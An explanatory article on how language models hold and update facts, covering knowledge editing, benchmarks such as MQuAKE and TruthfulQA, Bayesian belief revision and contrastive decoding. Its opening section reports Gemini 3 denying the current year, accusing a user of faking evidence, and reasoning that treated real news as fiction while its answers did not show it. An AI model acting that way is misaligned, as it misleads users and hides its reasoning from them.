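# Factual alignment of language models and their ability to update knowledge

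## What factual alignment and knowledge updating mean

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Training on a very large body of text leaves the model with a great deal of factual information, some of it wrong and some of it liable to go out of date. Factual alignment is the effort to make the model state what is true. Knowledge updating is replacing an answer the model has learned with a newer or better one after someone supplies the new fact. A model that never updates will eventually state falsehoods, so staying accurate depends on updating. However, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* that several methods for raising accuracy made models worse at accepting new facts.

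A November 2025 test of Google's Gemini 3 illustrates a failure to update. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried the model a day before its release on 18 November, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). Its training data ran only through 2024, as Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* notes. In Karpathy's account, quoted at length in the blog post *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, the model kept denying that the year was 2025, even after he gave it articles and images from that year. Its replies included claims that he had faked them with generative AI and a list of "dead giveaways" in real Wikipedia entries. Karpathy then noticed that he had left the Google Search tool off. After he turned it on, the model ran its own searches and corrected the date.

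This is one anecdote, and Karpathy thought he might have had an earlier version with a stale system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator places before the user's messages). But other users saw something similar. The same blog post reports the experience of Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter on AI. Her system prompt gave the correct date, yet the model's written reasoning treated her newsletter as fiction set in the future, while the edits it returned showed no sign of this. In February 2026, *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* described the same pattern with search switched on. When asked who leads the US Department of War, the model named the right person, but its reasoning had first suggested that search results dated 2026 might be "alternate reality or satire". The author reports that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer in the end. A model can therefore give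 an up-to-date answer while treating the new information as hypothetical in its reasoning, and a test that checks only the answer will miss this.

### Stored and supplied knowledge

At each step a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or a piece of one. The layers of the network turn the preceding text into a list of numbers, the hidden state. A final transformation turns the hidden state into one raw score per token, the logit. The softmax function then converts the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

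P(next token = i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

As an invented example, suppose the text so far is "The current year is", only two continuations matter, and the logits are 5 for "2024" and 3 for "2025". The gap of 2 gives "2024" a probability of about 0.88. If adding a 2025 news article before the sentence raises the logit of "2025" to 6, the probability of "2025" becomes about 0.73, making it the more likely answer. The article changes the model's input but not its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training.

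Stored knowledge is what a model can recall from its weights without a supplied document. Papers usually call it parametric knowledge, because the weights are the model's parameters. Supplied knowledge is whatever the prompt contains. A knowledge conflict occurs when the two give different answers. Stored knowledge is hard to inspect or correct because facts have no fixed location in the weights. In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) contrast a knowledge base, which keeps each fact in an explicit entry, with a neural network, which spreads its facts over many parameters.

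A model can also learn a fact in training, hold it in its weights, and still fail to state it when asked. Bi and colleagues describe this as a gap between "knowing" and "telling", and cite earlier work that traces many false statements to it. One way to make "knowing" measurable is to ask the model the same question many times. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes FAITH, a training method that samples several answers to each question and measures how consistent they are and how widely their meanings spread. From this, FAITH estimates whether the model has the knowledge and, separately, whether its answer reflects that knowledge, which gives four possible states. The estimate is indirect, since a model can also repeat the same mistake every time.

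This distinction affects which remedy to choose. If the fact is in the weights, a method can try to bring it out without teaching the model anything, for instance by shifting the hidden state or adjusting the logits while the model answers. If the fact is missing or outdated, the weights contain no correct version to bring out.

### Two senses of factual alignment

Factual alignment usually means training or steering a model towards true statements. Amatya and colleagues use the term "factuality alignment" in this sense for methods that developers apply after a model's initial training. This later training usually rewards answers that people prefer, but people can prefer an answer that contains errors. Factuality methods replace or supplement preference with another signal, such as the share of an answer's claims that are supported by evidence found in a search.

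The broader sense comes from the debate that Bi and colleagues opened. In the first version of their paper, in April 2024, they argued that research on factual alignment should pursue both accuracy and "knowledge flexibility", meaning that a model's knowledge should stay easy to update. In a later version, they wrote that a good model needs "both factual accuracy and context-faithfulness", the latter meaning that it answers according to the supplied text. Flexibility and context-faithfulness are different properties, as explained below.

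The two senses differ once facts change. A model that answers every question correctly on the day its training data ends fully meets the first standard. A year later, some of its answers are false because the facts have changed, even though the model is the same. Whether it meets the second standard depends on how it responds when someone gives it the new information.

### What counts as an edit

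Researchers write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, for example (United Kingdom, head of government, Keir Starmer). To check whether a model f has the fact, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQUAKE*, put the subject into a template for the relation, such as "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is", and compare the model's continuation with the object. An edit keeps the subject and the relation and swaps the object:

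e = (s, r, o → o*)

Knowledge editing takes a model f and a set of edits and produces an edited model f* that gives o* where f gave o, without anyone retraining the model from scratch. The definition covers a change in behaviour, however one brings it about. A new fact can reach a model by four routes:

- Someone writes the fact into the prompt. Researchers call this in-context editing when they use it as a form of knowledge editing. The change lasts as long as the text stays in the prompt.
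- Software retrieves the fact, from the web or a store of documents, and adds it to the prompt. Karpathy's search tool worked this way. So does MeLLo, a system that Zhong and colleagues built: it keeps edited facts in a separate memory, has the model break a question into smaller ones, and checks each tentative answer against the memory.
- An editing procedure computes a targeted change to the weights. De Cao and colleagues trained a second network to predict what that change should be for a given fact.
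- The developer trains the model further on newer text. This can bring in many facts at once, but De Cao and colleagues point out that retraining a large model on revised data costs more than most groups can afford.

De Cao and colleagues also gave an early formal definition of a good weight edit. Given an input x, the model's current answer y and the desired answer a, they look for new weights θ′ such that f(x; θ′) prefers a while every other prediction stays the same. Their example is a model that gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia and should give "Windhoek". They measure four things: how often the edit succeeds, how many unrelated answers stay the same, how often paraphrases of the question also get the new answer, and how much general performance on the task drops, calculated as 1 minus the ratio of accuracy after the edit to accuracy before it.

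### Why one change must carry over to others

Keeping every other prediction unchanged is a sensible safeguard when updating the capital of Namibia, but it can cause errors when other facts depend on the one being updated. Zhong and colleagues give the example of the British Prime Minister changing from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, which also changes the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" The answer changed again when Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer on 20 July 2026 (Hindustan Times, *Andy Burnham family*, 2026). The month before, it was Starmer's wife, Victoria (The Business Times, *A decade of chaos*, 2026), and it is now Marie-France van Heel (Cleary and Sutherland, *Meet Marie-France van Heel, Wife of Britain's New Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026).

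Answering the question takes two steps, or "hops". The model has to find the prime minister and then that person's spouse, so the object of the first triple becomes the subject of the second:

| | First hop | Second hop | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (United Kingdom, head of government, Keir Starmer) | (Keir Starmer, spouse, Victoria Starmer) | Victoria Starmer |
| After | (United Kingdom, head of government, Andy Burnham) | (Andy Burnham, spouse, Marie-France van Heel) | Marie-France van Heel |

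Only the fact in the first hop has been edited. Burnham and van Heel have been married since October 2000, and he stood twice for the Labour leadership before he won it, so a model with training data from 2024 may well already have the second fact, their marriage. It then needs to connect the supplied fact with the stored one. If it lacks the second fact, someone has to supply that as well.

An edited model can go wrong in several ways. It may name Burnham as prime minister but still give Victoria Starmer as the prime minister's wife, which suggests that it has learned a new response to one phrasing and little else. It may change too much and name van Heel as Starmer's wife. It may also lose facts about the past, such as that Starmer was prime minister in June 2026. Finally, some facts tend to change together even though one change does not imply the other. Cleary and Sutherland report that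 Burnham was mayor of Greater Manchester until June 2026, so his new job is a reason to doubt a stored answer about who the mayor is, though it does not reveal who the new mayor is.

The spouse question also shows a weakness in the 2021 criterion. De Cao and colleagues state informally that an answer should change if a revised fact influences it, but their working test checks whether the answers to a finite set of other questions stay the same. If that set included the question about the prime minister's spouse, a correct new answer would count as damage. Defining an edit includes deciding which other answers should change, and a list of isolated triples does not specify this.

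### What the main benchmarks measure

Four tests come up constantly in research on accuracy and updating.

TruthfulQA has 817 questions, many of them about common misconceptions that a model imitating human text will tend to repeat. In the multiple-choice version, researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to true and false answers, without showing it the options. The MC1 score is the share of questions on which the single correct answer gets the highest probability, and MC2 is the share of probability that falls on the true answers. Other researchers grade answers the model writes itself.

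FActScore evaluates longer text, in practice short biographies. It splits a biography into atomic facts, statements that each carry one piece of information, and checks each against a reference source. The score is the share of facts that the source supports, so 26 supported facts out of 40 would give 65%. The score covers only what the model wrote. In the tests by Bi and colleagues, the unmodified 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model scored 63.8% but responded to only 37.5% of the prompts. Later work has also found that true but irrelevant claims count towards such scores.

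SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions, with each reply graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Accuracy can be measured over all questions or over only those the model attempted. With 30 correct replies, 20 incorrect and 50 not attempted, these two measures are 30% and 60%. Their harmonic mean, here 40%, keeps a model from scoring well by declining nearly every question.

MQuAKE is the one of the four that tests updating. Its questions have two to four hops, like the one about the prime minister's spouse. Zhong and colleagues built it in two parts. MQuAKE-T has 1,868 cases based on real changes between the April 2021 and April 2023 copies of Wikidata, a public database of facts. MQuAKE-CF has 9,218 cases based on invented, or counterfactual, edits. In one, the creator of the film WALL-E becomes James Watt and the University of Glasgow moves to Beijing, so the headquarters of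 the creator's employer changes from Emeryville to Beijing. Each case has three wordings of the question, and the model gets credit if it answers any of them correctly. MQuAKE includes only chains whose unedited facts the model GPT-J could already recall, so at least for GPT-J, a wrong answer after an edit is unlikely to come from not knowing the other facts in the chain.

### Updating is not the same as following the text

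Invented edits are useful in experiments because the model cannot have learned the "right" answer beforehand, so a right answer must come from the edit. But that answer is false, so MQuAKE-CF measures agreement with the edit rather than agreement with the world, which TruthfulQA, FActScore and SimpleQA measure. Bi and colleagues explicitly use MQuAKE-CF to measure context-faithfulness, which they take to require that a model fully accept what the context provides, even when it contradicts the model's stored knowledge. One of their test prompts states that the official language of the United States is German, and their listed failures include an output that objects that the language is not German and is primarily English. The output did fail to follow the prompt, but anyone sincerely asking the question would want that objection.

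A model that adopts whatever its documents state is perfectly context-faithful, but it is only as accurate as those documents. If the document is right in 70 of 100 knowledge conflicts and the stored answer is right in the other 30, this model gives 70 correct answers, and a model that ignores every document gives 30. To do better than 70, a model has to revise its answer when the document is the better source and keep its answer otherwise. The first of these is warranted revision, which means changing from a wrong answer to a right one because of good evidence. Measures of context-faithfulness capture it only when the supplied text happens to be true.

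A misleading document can be genuine but out of date. The Business Times article of June 2026 describes Starmer as prime minister, which was accurate when it appeared. A search system could easily return it months later alongside *PM meeting with His Royal Highness The Prince of Wales* (2026), a Prime Minister's Office press release of 24 November that names Burnham. Because the two conflict, a model has to compare their dates.

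For some tasks, such as extracting figures from a contract or working within a fictional setting, the user wants the model simply to follow the text. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may fall back on its training data when a prompt contradicts real-world facts, and gives the example of a prompt in which crabs are fictional. The guide recommends telling the model that the supplied context is the only source of truth and that it should treat anything missing from the context as "completely untruthful". A model that followed this instruction with only the June article in its prompt would name Keir Starmer as prime minister in December 2026.

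## Why confidence in a fact can make it harder to revise

In the April 2024 version of their paper, Bi and colleagues described strong belief in knowledge and easy modification of it as a "natural paradox". Simple arithmetic supports part of this. Suppose a model has a stored answer, someone supplies a document with a different answer, and exactly one of the two is right. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for changing a probability in the light of evidence, then takes this form:

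posterior odds = prior odds × strength of the evidence

The odds are the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other, before the document arrives (prior) and afterwards (posterior). The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the document would be to turn up if one answer were true than if the other were. Take a document that is 20 times as likely to appear if the new answer is true:

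| Confidence in the old answer | Odds before, old to new | Odds after, old to new | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 9 to 20 | 31% |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 99 to 20 | 83% |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 999 to 20 | 98% |

The document overturns the old answer at 90% confidence but not at 99%, even though it divides the odds by 20 in every row. A second document of equal strength would bring the 99% case down to about 20%, if it is independent of the first. Evidence has no effect only when confidence is exactly 100%.

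### When keeping the old answer is right

A model that is 99% confident in an answer is right to resist a document that contradicts it if that confidence is calibrated, meaning that such answers are right 99 times in 100. Of 1,000 such answers, 990 would be right and 10 wrong. If contradicting documents turned up for 80% of the wrong answers and 4% of the right ones, a ratio of 20 to 1, a model that always accepted the documents would correct about 8 wrong answers and replace about 40 right ones with errors.

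Now suppose the model has the same 99% confidence but only 900 of the 1,000 facts are right. The documents correct 80 real errors and contradict 36 right answers, so the stored answer is right in only 31% of the conflicts. Starting from 99%, the model still estimates an 83% chance that its stored answer is right, so it keeps that answer each time. It weighs the evidence correctly but starts with more confidence than its accuracy justifies.

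### Facts that expire

Confidence in the name of an office-holder should fall with time because the person may leave, whereas a birthplace does not change. Suppose an office-holder has a 15% chance of leaving each year. A model that was 99% sure of the name when its data ended should, two years later and without further news, be only about 72% sure that the same person holds the office (0.99 × 0.85 × 0.85). The 20-to-1 document then lowers that confidence to about 11%. The same document would lower 99% confidence in a birthplace to only 83%.

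The current year is the extreme case, because it is certain to change. Gemini 3's claim to Karpathy that it was still 2024 relied on the assumption that no time had passed since its training data ended. There were good grounds for confidence about when the data ended, but not for that assumption.

In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), a chapter of Peter Gärdenfors's collection *Belief Revision*, Katsuno and Mendelzon use "update" for changing a knowledge base because the world has changed, and "revision" for adding new information about a world that has not. They argue that no single set of rules suits both. Knowledge updating in language models covers both, and each should leave the model with different beliefs about the old fact and its source. When someone new takes office, the old fact is still true of the earlier period, and its source was not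 mistaken. But if a better biography corrects a birthplace, the old fact was never true, which is a reason to trust its source less.

### Why sharper probabilities do not flip an answer

Bi and colleagues attribute the loss of updating to overconfidence: accuracy methods make a model too sure of its stored knowledge. However, making a model surer of everything would not produce this loss. Developers can sharpen all of a model's probabilities together by dividing every logit by a number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. The odds between any two tokens i and j are then

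P(i) / P(j) = exp((zᵢ − zⱼ) / T)

The token with the larger logit remains more likely for every positive T. A model that always picks the most likely token gives the same answer as before, and one that samples from the probabilities gives the second most likely token less often.

The earlier example about the current year shows how sharpening affects a conflict between the model's memory and a document. In that example, a 2025 article raised the logit of "2025" from 3 to 6, against 5 for "2024". Adding 3 to a logit multiplies the odds by e³, or about 20, so the article has the same strength as the document in the table. Halving the temperature makes the model more confident both with and without the article. The probability of "2024" without the article rises from 0.88 to 0.98, and the probability of "2025" with the article rises from 0.73 to 0.88.

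Going from 90% to 99% flipped the answer in the table because the table raises only the prior and leaves the evidence at 20 to 1. Sharpening strong enough to turn 90% into 99% would also turn evidence of 20 to 1 into about 526 to 1, and the probability of the old answer would fall from 31% to 16%. To cause a conflict, a method has to favour the stored answer over the supplied one. For example, adding 1.5 to the logit of "2024" while the article is present would cut the probability of "2025" to 38%. Contrastive decoding, which picks words by comparing the model with a weaker model or an earlier layer, can change the order of answers in this way. Measurements by Bi and colleagues also point to this kind of change. With the new fact in the prompt, every method they tested raised the average probability of tokens for the stored answer and lowered it for the supplied one, although the unmodified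 models mostly gave the supplied answer a much higher probability.

### What a Bayesian standard asks of an edited model

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, treat knowledge editing as a case of belief revision, the old philosophical problem of how a rational agent should change its beliefs on learning something new. Their standard is an agent whose degrees of belief obey the laws of probability and change by Bayes' theorem. To meet it, a model that learns a new fact must also adjust the probabilities of related claims by the right amount. For example, learning that an athlete listed as a forward is a striker should make football more likely than basketball as the athlete's sport, though not certain.

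A typical editing request does not contain enough information to apply this standard. It might give only the words "The Space Needle is in" and the desired continuation "London", with no source or supporting evidence to assess. It also does not indicate who is asking. A developer correcting a model wants the edit to succeed, while a public chatbot should doubt some of what strangers tell it. Hase and colleagues point out that editing benchmarks do not separate these cases.

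Even with a trusted source, the correct result may be unclear. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau turned out to be compatriots, they might both be American, both Canadian or both something else, and there is no answer key for how probable each option is. Two rational agents with different background beliefs can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. A strange answer after an edit may therefore be a failure of revision or a reasonable consequence of something else the model has stored. Hase and colleagues add that almost all editing tests replace a true answer with a false one. Since earlier work found it easier to introduce falsehoods than to correct mistakes, high scores on these tests may overstate how well a method corrects errors.

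To get a case with a definite right answer, they built an artificial world. They took people, places and other entities from Wikidata, made some facts depend on others (where someone studied affects their likely occupation, for instance), and generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences. They trained a small language model of 83 million parameters from scratch on these sentences, and it memorised over 90% of the 100,000 true facts. They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. This model adds one to the number of times each possible object has appeared, then divides each result by the total to get that object's probability. An edit adds a specified number of sightings to the count. Suppose there are three possible universities for a person, and only one appears in the corpus. If it appears 9 times, a rival needs 208 sightings to reach a probability of 95%. If it appears 19 times,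 the rival needs 398.

Hase and colleagues then edited the language model with a small targeted round of training and compared it with the Bayesian model on 5,000 cases. The two models agreed on the edited fact every time, and facts about other people hardly changed. But where the edit should have changed the answer to a dependent question, agreement with the Bayesian model fell from 97% before the edit to 1% after it. In one case they changed a woman's university, which in this world made politician her most likely occupation, but the language model still answered Hollywood producer. It also did not rate the sentence asserting the new university as true.

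Hase and colleagues tested one editing method on a tiny model, and they acknowledge that a larger model might do better. But unlike most editing results, theirs does not depend on a debatable answer key. It also shows that a model can be easy to modify in the narrow sense and still fail to revise its knowledge.

### Whether a model's probabilities are beliefs

The odds argument assumes that a model has something like a degree of belief, which Hase and colleagues give reasons to doubt. A model trained on text by many authors may reproduce the beliefs of whichever author the prompt suggests, without having a single set of its own. A model can also express uncertainty in two ways. It can give "Cowboy Carter" a probability of 80% as the name of Beyoncé's latest album, or it can give a probability of 100% to the answer "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it". An edit that raises the token probability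 to 95% need not change the stated confidence, and nobody knows which better reflects what the model has stored.

One test of a model's beliefs is whether they are coherent. Someone who puts 60% on one outcome and 50% on the only alternative fails this test, because they would pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that returns exactly 1. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) looked for such guaranteed losses in the probabilities that three models gave for future events. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, they found guaranteed losses in more than half of the scenarios for nearly every combination of model and rule. Within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4. Coherence thus seems to be a property of a conversation more than of the model. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) uses a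 different test. It examines whether a model's reported probabilities match its actions, and notes that a decision-maker can truthfully hold beliefs that are not fully consistent with one another.

Researchers have also tested whether models update their probabilities as Bayes' theorem requires. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared expected with observed changes across five model families and found closer agreement in larger and more capable models. Filbry and colleagues gave models an invented world of protein classes and stated all the necessary probabilities in the prompt. Without written reasoning, the models' final probability for the correct class was at least 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian agent's. With reasoning, recent models came close to the exact answer on the simple version, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on a harder version once it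 could run code. Current models can therefore do the calculation, but the prompt in this test supplied the prior, so no model had to give up an answer it had learned in training.

Results are less encouraging when models start with their own opinions. A Bayesian's current belief should not predict how that belief will change next, because anyone who expects to become more confident already has reason to be. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used another model to rate how strongly each answer favoured a claim before and after reasoning, then measured whether the first rating predicted the shift. In 51 of 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning, higher initial confidence went with a larger upward shift. On forecasting questions, set-ups where this pattern was stronger also made worse predictions. He and colleagues studied only the models' own reasoning and left responses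 to new outside evidence for later work.

A model's confidence also poorly predicts whether it will resist misleading information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, selected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly 30 times out of 30. With misleading material in the prompt, accuracy fell to 33.8%. In one case, the model consistently named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when other apparent participants agreed on him. Since a few unsupported opinions were enough to change the answer, giving it 30 times probably did not mean the model was nearly certain.

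A better predictor was how well the model answered related questions. Among facts that a model always got right, Xu and colleagues compared the 35% whose related questions it answered best with the 35% whose related questions it answered worst. Under pressure from others' answers, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the first group and 28.8 on the second, and three other models showed similar gaps. The study used only facts that do not change over time, so resisting a false claim was always right. On a question whose answer does change, such as who holds an office, the same resistance could keep a model from accepting a correct update.

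### Does strong belief rule out easy revision?

The "natural paradox" closely resembles a philosophical puzzle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* traces to Saul Kripke. If I know that something is true, then I know that any evidence against it is misleading, and I should disregard misleading evidence. I would then be justified in ignoring all future evidence against anything I know. Gilbert Harman replied that new evidence can change what I know. I may know now that my car is in the car park, but after a reliable colleague reports seeing it towed away, I may no longer know that, and so may no longer know that the report is misleading.

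The odds illustrate Harman's reply. If a model's 99% confidence is calibrated, a 20-to-1 document against its answer is still more likely than not to be contradicting a true answer. Once such a document arrives, the model's confidence should fall to 83%, and after a second, independent document of the same strength, to 20%. The dogmatist's mistake is to keep using 99%. Harman's reply has a known gap, because weak evidence may leave knowledge intact, and the dogmatist could then still ignore that evidence. A reasoner who works with degrees of belief avoids this problem because weak evidence always shifts the odds a little, and many small shifts add up.

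Bi and colleagues are right that, for a given piece of evidence, a stronger belief is less likely to give way. But strong enough evidence can still easily overturn a strong belief. If a source's report is 2,000 times more likely when a belief is false than when it is true, the report would lower confidence in that belief from 99% to about 5%. A well-calibrated reasoner would be confident about birthplaces, much less confident that last year's office-holders are still in office, and responsive to good evidence on both. It could also answer questions within a fictional premise without changing its beliefs, which would be enough to handle many of the invented edits that Bi and colleagues used. The drop they measured has to be explained by how particular methods work, because the logic of belief does not require it.

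Present models do not reliably show this selective firmness. The philosopher W. V. Quine pictured knowledge as a web, with logic and well-established science at the core and particular observations at the edge, where people revise first. Kim and Thorne (2024), in *Epistemology of Language Models*, gave models observations that clashed with general scientific facts. Flan-T5-XXL protected the general fact in 83% of cases when asked for the best explanation, but in only 7% when asked which of two statements to revise. GPT-4 chose to revise the fact that the kidney is in the abdomen rather than the assumption that nobody had made a mistake. Some of the failures may come from misreading, because the revision task required a model to pick a negatively worded sentence to withdraw. These are also older models. But if rewording the question can change whether a model gives up basic anatomy or a single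 odd observation, its resistance in one format is weak evidence of how firmly it holds the fact.

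## Methods that raise accuracy while the model answers

Bi and colleagues concentrated on five methods that try to bring out facts a model already has. Each acts while the model is choosing its next token. CD, DoLa and ICD are contrastive methods, which compare the model's probabilities with those of a less reliable source and favour the tokens on which the two differ. ITI and TruthX edit activations, the internal signals from which the probabilities are later computed. All five first appeared between October 2022 and February 2024, and their inventors tested them on models that are old and small by current standards, mostly from Meta's LLaMA family. The original results are now mainly of historical interest, but the mechanisms still matter because they suggest why a method could make a model keep an old answer when the prompt contains a new one.

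### CD: a large model against a small one

Small models make many of the same mistakes as large ones, such as repeating themselves or drifting off topic, but make them more often. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, used this to find better text without any training. Their method needs a prompt, a strong model and a weak model, ideally from the same family. At each step both models give a probability to every token x, and the method computes a score:

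score(x) = log [ p_strong(x) / p_weak(x) ], if p_strong(x) ≥ α × the highest p_strong of any token

score(x) = −∞, otherwise

The output is the continuation with the highest total score found by a search. A token scores well if the strong model gives it a much higher probability than the weak model does. In one example, the correct continuation "1961" was chosen even though the strong model gave it a probability of only 0.1, because the more likely tokens were repetitions that the weak model also rated as likely.

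The condition with α, which Li, Holtzman and colleagues set to 0.1, removes tokens with a low probability under the strong model. Without it, the nonsense token "NetMessage" would have been chosen in the same example, because its probability, though only 3 in a billion under the strong model, was tens of thousands of times smaller under the weak one. The condition also preserves easy choices. After "unic", both models give the rest of "unicorn" a probability of about 99%, so the log ratio is close to zero, but the right token is still chosen because no other token passes the threshold.

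Li, Holtzman and colleagues tested CD for fluency and coherence; it was not originally a method for factual accuracy. For coherence, human readers preferred CD's text 2.6 times as often as text from a standard sampling method. The researchers gave the weak model only the last token of the prompt and the strong model the whole prompt. Later users of CD did not always keep this restriction, which matters a good deal for new facts.

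### DoLa: a late layer against an early one

*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) replaces the weak model with an earlier layer of the same model. Normally, only the last layer's hidden state is transformed into logits. DoLa applies the same transformation to earlier layers too, which gives provisional probabilities q_j for each candidate layer j. In the paper's example, the wrong answer "Seattle" has a similar probability at every layer, while the right answer "Olympia" becomes more probable in the later layers. Subtracting the early layer therefore favours "Olympia".

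For each token, DoLa goes through these steps:

1. Compute the final layer's probabilities q_N and those of the candidate early layers.
2. Choose the early layer M whose probabilities differ most from q_N. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.
3. Give each token the score log [ q_N(x) / q_M(x) ], with the same plausibility condition as in CD.
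4. Turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax and choose the next token from them.

DoLa increased generation time by only 1 to 8%. Chuang and colleagues reported that it raised the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA's TruthfulQA scores from 25.6% to 32.2% on MC1 and from 40.6% to 63.8% on MC2. For written answers, they multiplied the share that were truthful by the share that were informative, and this combined score rose by 12 to 17 points across four model sizes. When asked for the date the Declaration of Independence was signed, the unmodified model gave 4 July 1776, and DoLa corrected this to 2 August. But when asked about the effects of red shoes, the unmodified model declined to comment, while DoLa gave a false answer.

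Their comparison with CD shows why the combined score is needed. With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA as the weak model, CD raised the truthfulness of the 33-billion-parameter model from 62.5% to 81.5%, largely because the model answered "I have no comment" to 62.7% of the questions, up from 38.1%. Chuang and colleagues suspected that the larger model was better at following the prompt, which suggested this reply, and that CD amplified the difference. Contrasting two sources amplifies any difference between them, not only differences in factual knowledge.

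### ICD: a model against a copy trained to hallucinate

The two contrasts above rely on a weak source that happens to know less. Induce-then-contrast decoding, or ICD, makes one on purpose. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations*, a paper that first circulated in 2023, produce an untruthful version of a model, usually by fine-tuning a copy on false statements. A prompt that asks for falsehoods can serve the same purpose. Both versions then read the text at each step, and the method rewards tokens that the original prefers and penalises tokens that the untruthful copy prefers. Leaving aside the weight that sets how strongly the original counts, the score is

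score(x) = log p_original(x) − log p_untruthful(x)

ICD's two models differ mainly in the induced errors, so the difference between them should have more to do with facts than it does in CD. Zhang, Cui and colleagues reported that ICD brought the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model level with ChatGPT on TruthfulQA, and Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model level with GPT-4. A successor, *DHI* (2026), induces the errors from ordinary factual datasets, rather than special false data, by changing the training objective.

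### How a contrast can reject a new fact

All three contrasts favour tokens that the better source likes more than the worse one does. A fact in the prompt may be available to both. Suppose a prompt states that Andy Burnham has replaced Keir Starmer as British Prime Minister, and then asks who holds the office. The strong model remembers Starmer well, so it hesitates a little. The weak model remembers less about British politics but can copy a name from the prompt. These probabilities are invented:

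| Answer | Strong model | Weak model | Ratio | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnham (new) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.18 |
| Starmer (old) | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 1.79 |

Either model on its own would answer "Burnham". Contrasting them gives "Starmer", because the strong model's extra knowledge is mostly knowledge of the old fact. The plausibility condition does not prevent this, because the probability of "Starmer" is well above the threshold of 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Converting the two scores back into probabilities would give "Starmer" 83%.

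The old answer overtakes the new one when the weak source favours the new answer by larger odds than the strong source does (10 to 1 against 2 to 1 in the table) and the old answer passes the plausibility condition. With α at 0.1, no rival can pass once the strong model gives the new answer a probability above about 0.91. In the tests by Bi and colleagues, the unmodified models' probabilities for the supplied answer clustered between 0.8 and 1.0, so the contrast could not have flipped many of those answers at the deciding token. It could still have acted earlier in a longer piece of reasoning, where the model's probabilities were more evenly spread.

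This account is a hypothesis, but an observation by Chuang and colleagues makes it plausible for DoLa. In the 32-layer LLaMA, predictions for words copied from the question, such as "Nobel Prize", settled by the middle layers and then hardly changed. Predictions for names and dates the model had to recall, such as "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", were still changing in the last few layers. If a new fact behaves like other copied words, the early layer will already favour it and the subtraction will penalise it, while a recalled answer will gain probability in the late layers. But the copied words in that example did not compete with a stored answer, and a new fact that does may take longer to settle.

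ICD could help or hurt the new answer given in the prompt. If the untruthful copy still repeats what the prompt states, it acts like the weak model in the table. If the false training has also taught it to contradict the prompt, subtracting its predictions favors the new answer.

A direct test would record both sources' probabilities for the old and new answers at the first token where the answers differ. If the hypothesis is right, answers should flip back to the old fact mainly where the weak source favours the new answer by larger odds than the strong source does. A simple experiment for CD and ICD would be to hide the new fact from the weak model. In the example, the weak model might then give "Burnham" 0.01 and "Starmer" 0.05. The ratios of strong to weak probability would become 60 for "Burnham" and 6 for "Starmer", so the new answer would win. The original CD had roughly this arrangement,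 since its weak model saw only the last token of the prompt. Some methods that deliberately favour the supplied fact also contrast a model with and without the context. Hiding the fact would strongly support the hypothesis if it restored most of the lost updating, but if the losses stayed the same, something else would be causing them.

### ITI: pushing selected attention heads

Activation editing intervenes before the model computes any probabilities. Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads, which collect information from earlier tokens and add it to the hidden state. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) looked for heads whose signals differ between true and false answers. They turned TruthfulQA into 5,918 question-answer pairs, each labelled true or false, ran the model on every pair, and recorded each head's output at the last token.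 For each head, they then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from that head's output alone whether the answer is true.

Probes on many heads did no better than chance, but the best probe was right 83.3% of the time. The model did far worse when it had to write the answers. Li, Patel and colleagues took this gap as a sign that the model has information about truth that it does not use in its answers.

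ITI keeps the K heads with the most accurate probes. For each of these it finds a direction θ, which runs from the average signal for false answers to the average signal for true ones. While the model answers, ITI adds a push along θ in every selected head and at every token:

x(l+1) = x(l) + Σₕ Qₕ ( Attₕ(Pₕ x(l)) + α σₕ θₕ )

Here x(l) is the hidden state entering the attention step of layer l. Pₕ maps it into the smaller space in which head h works, Attₕ is the head's ordinary computation, and Qₕ maps the result back. The last term is the only change to the original model. In it, σₕ is how much the head's signal normally varies along θₕ, and α sets the strength of the shift. Li, Patel and colleagues chose 48 heads and set α to 15. The term is zero for all other heads.

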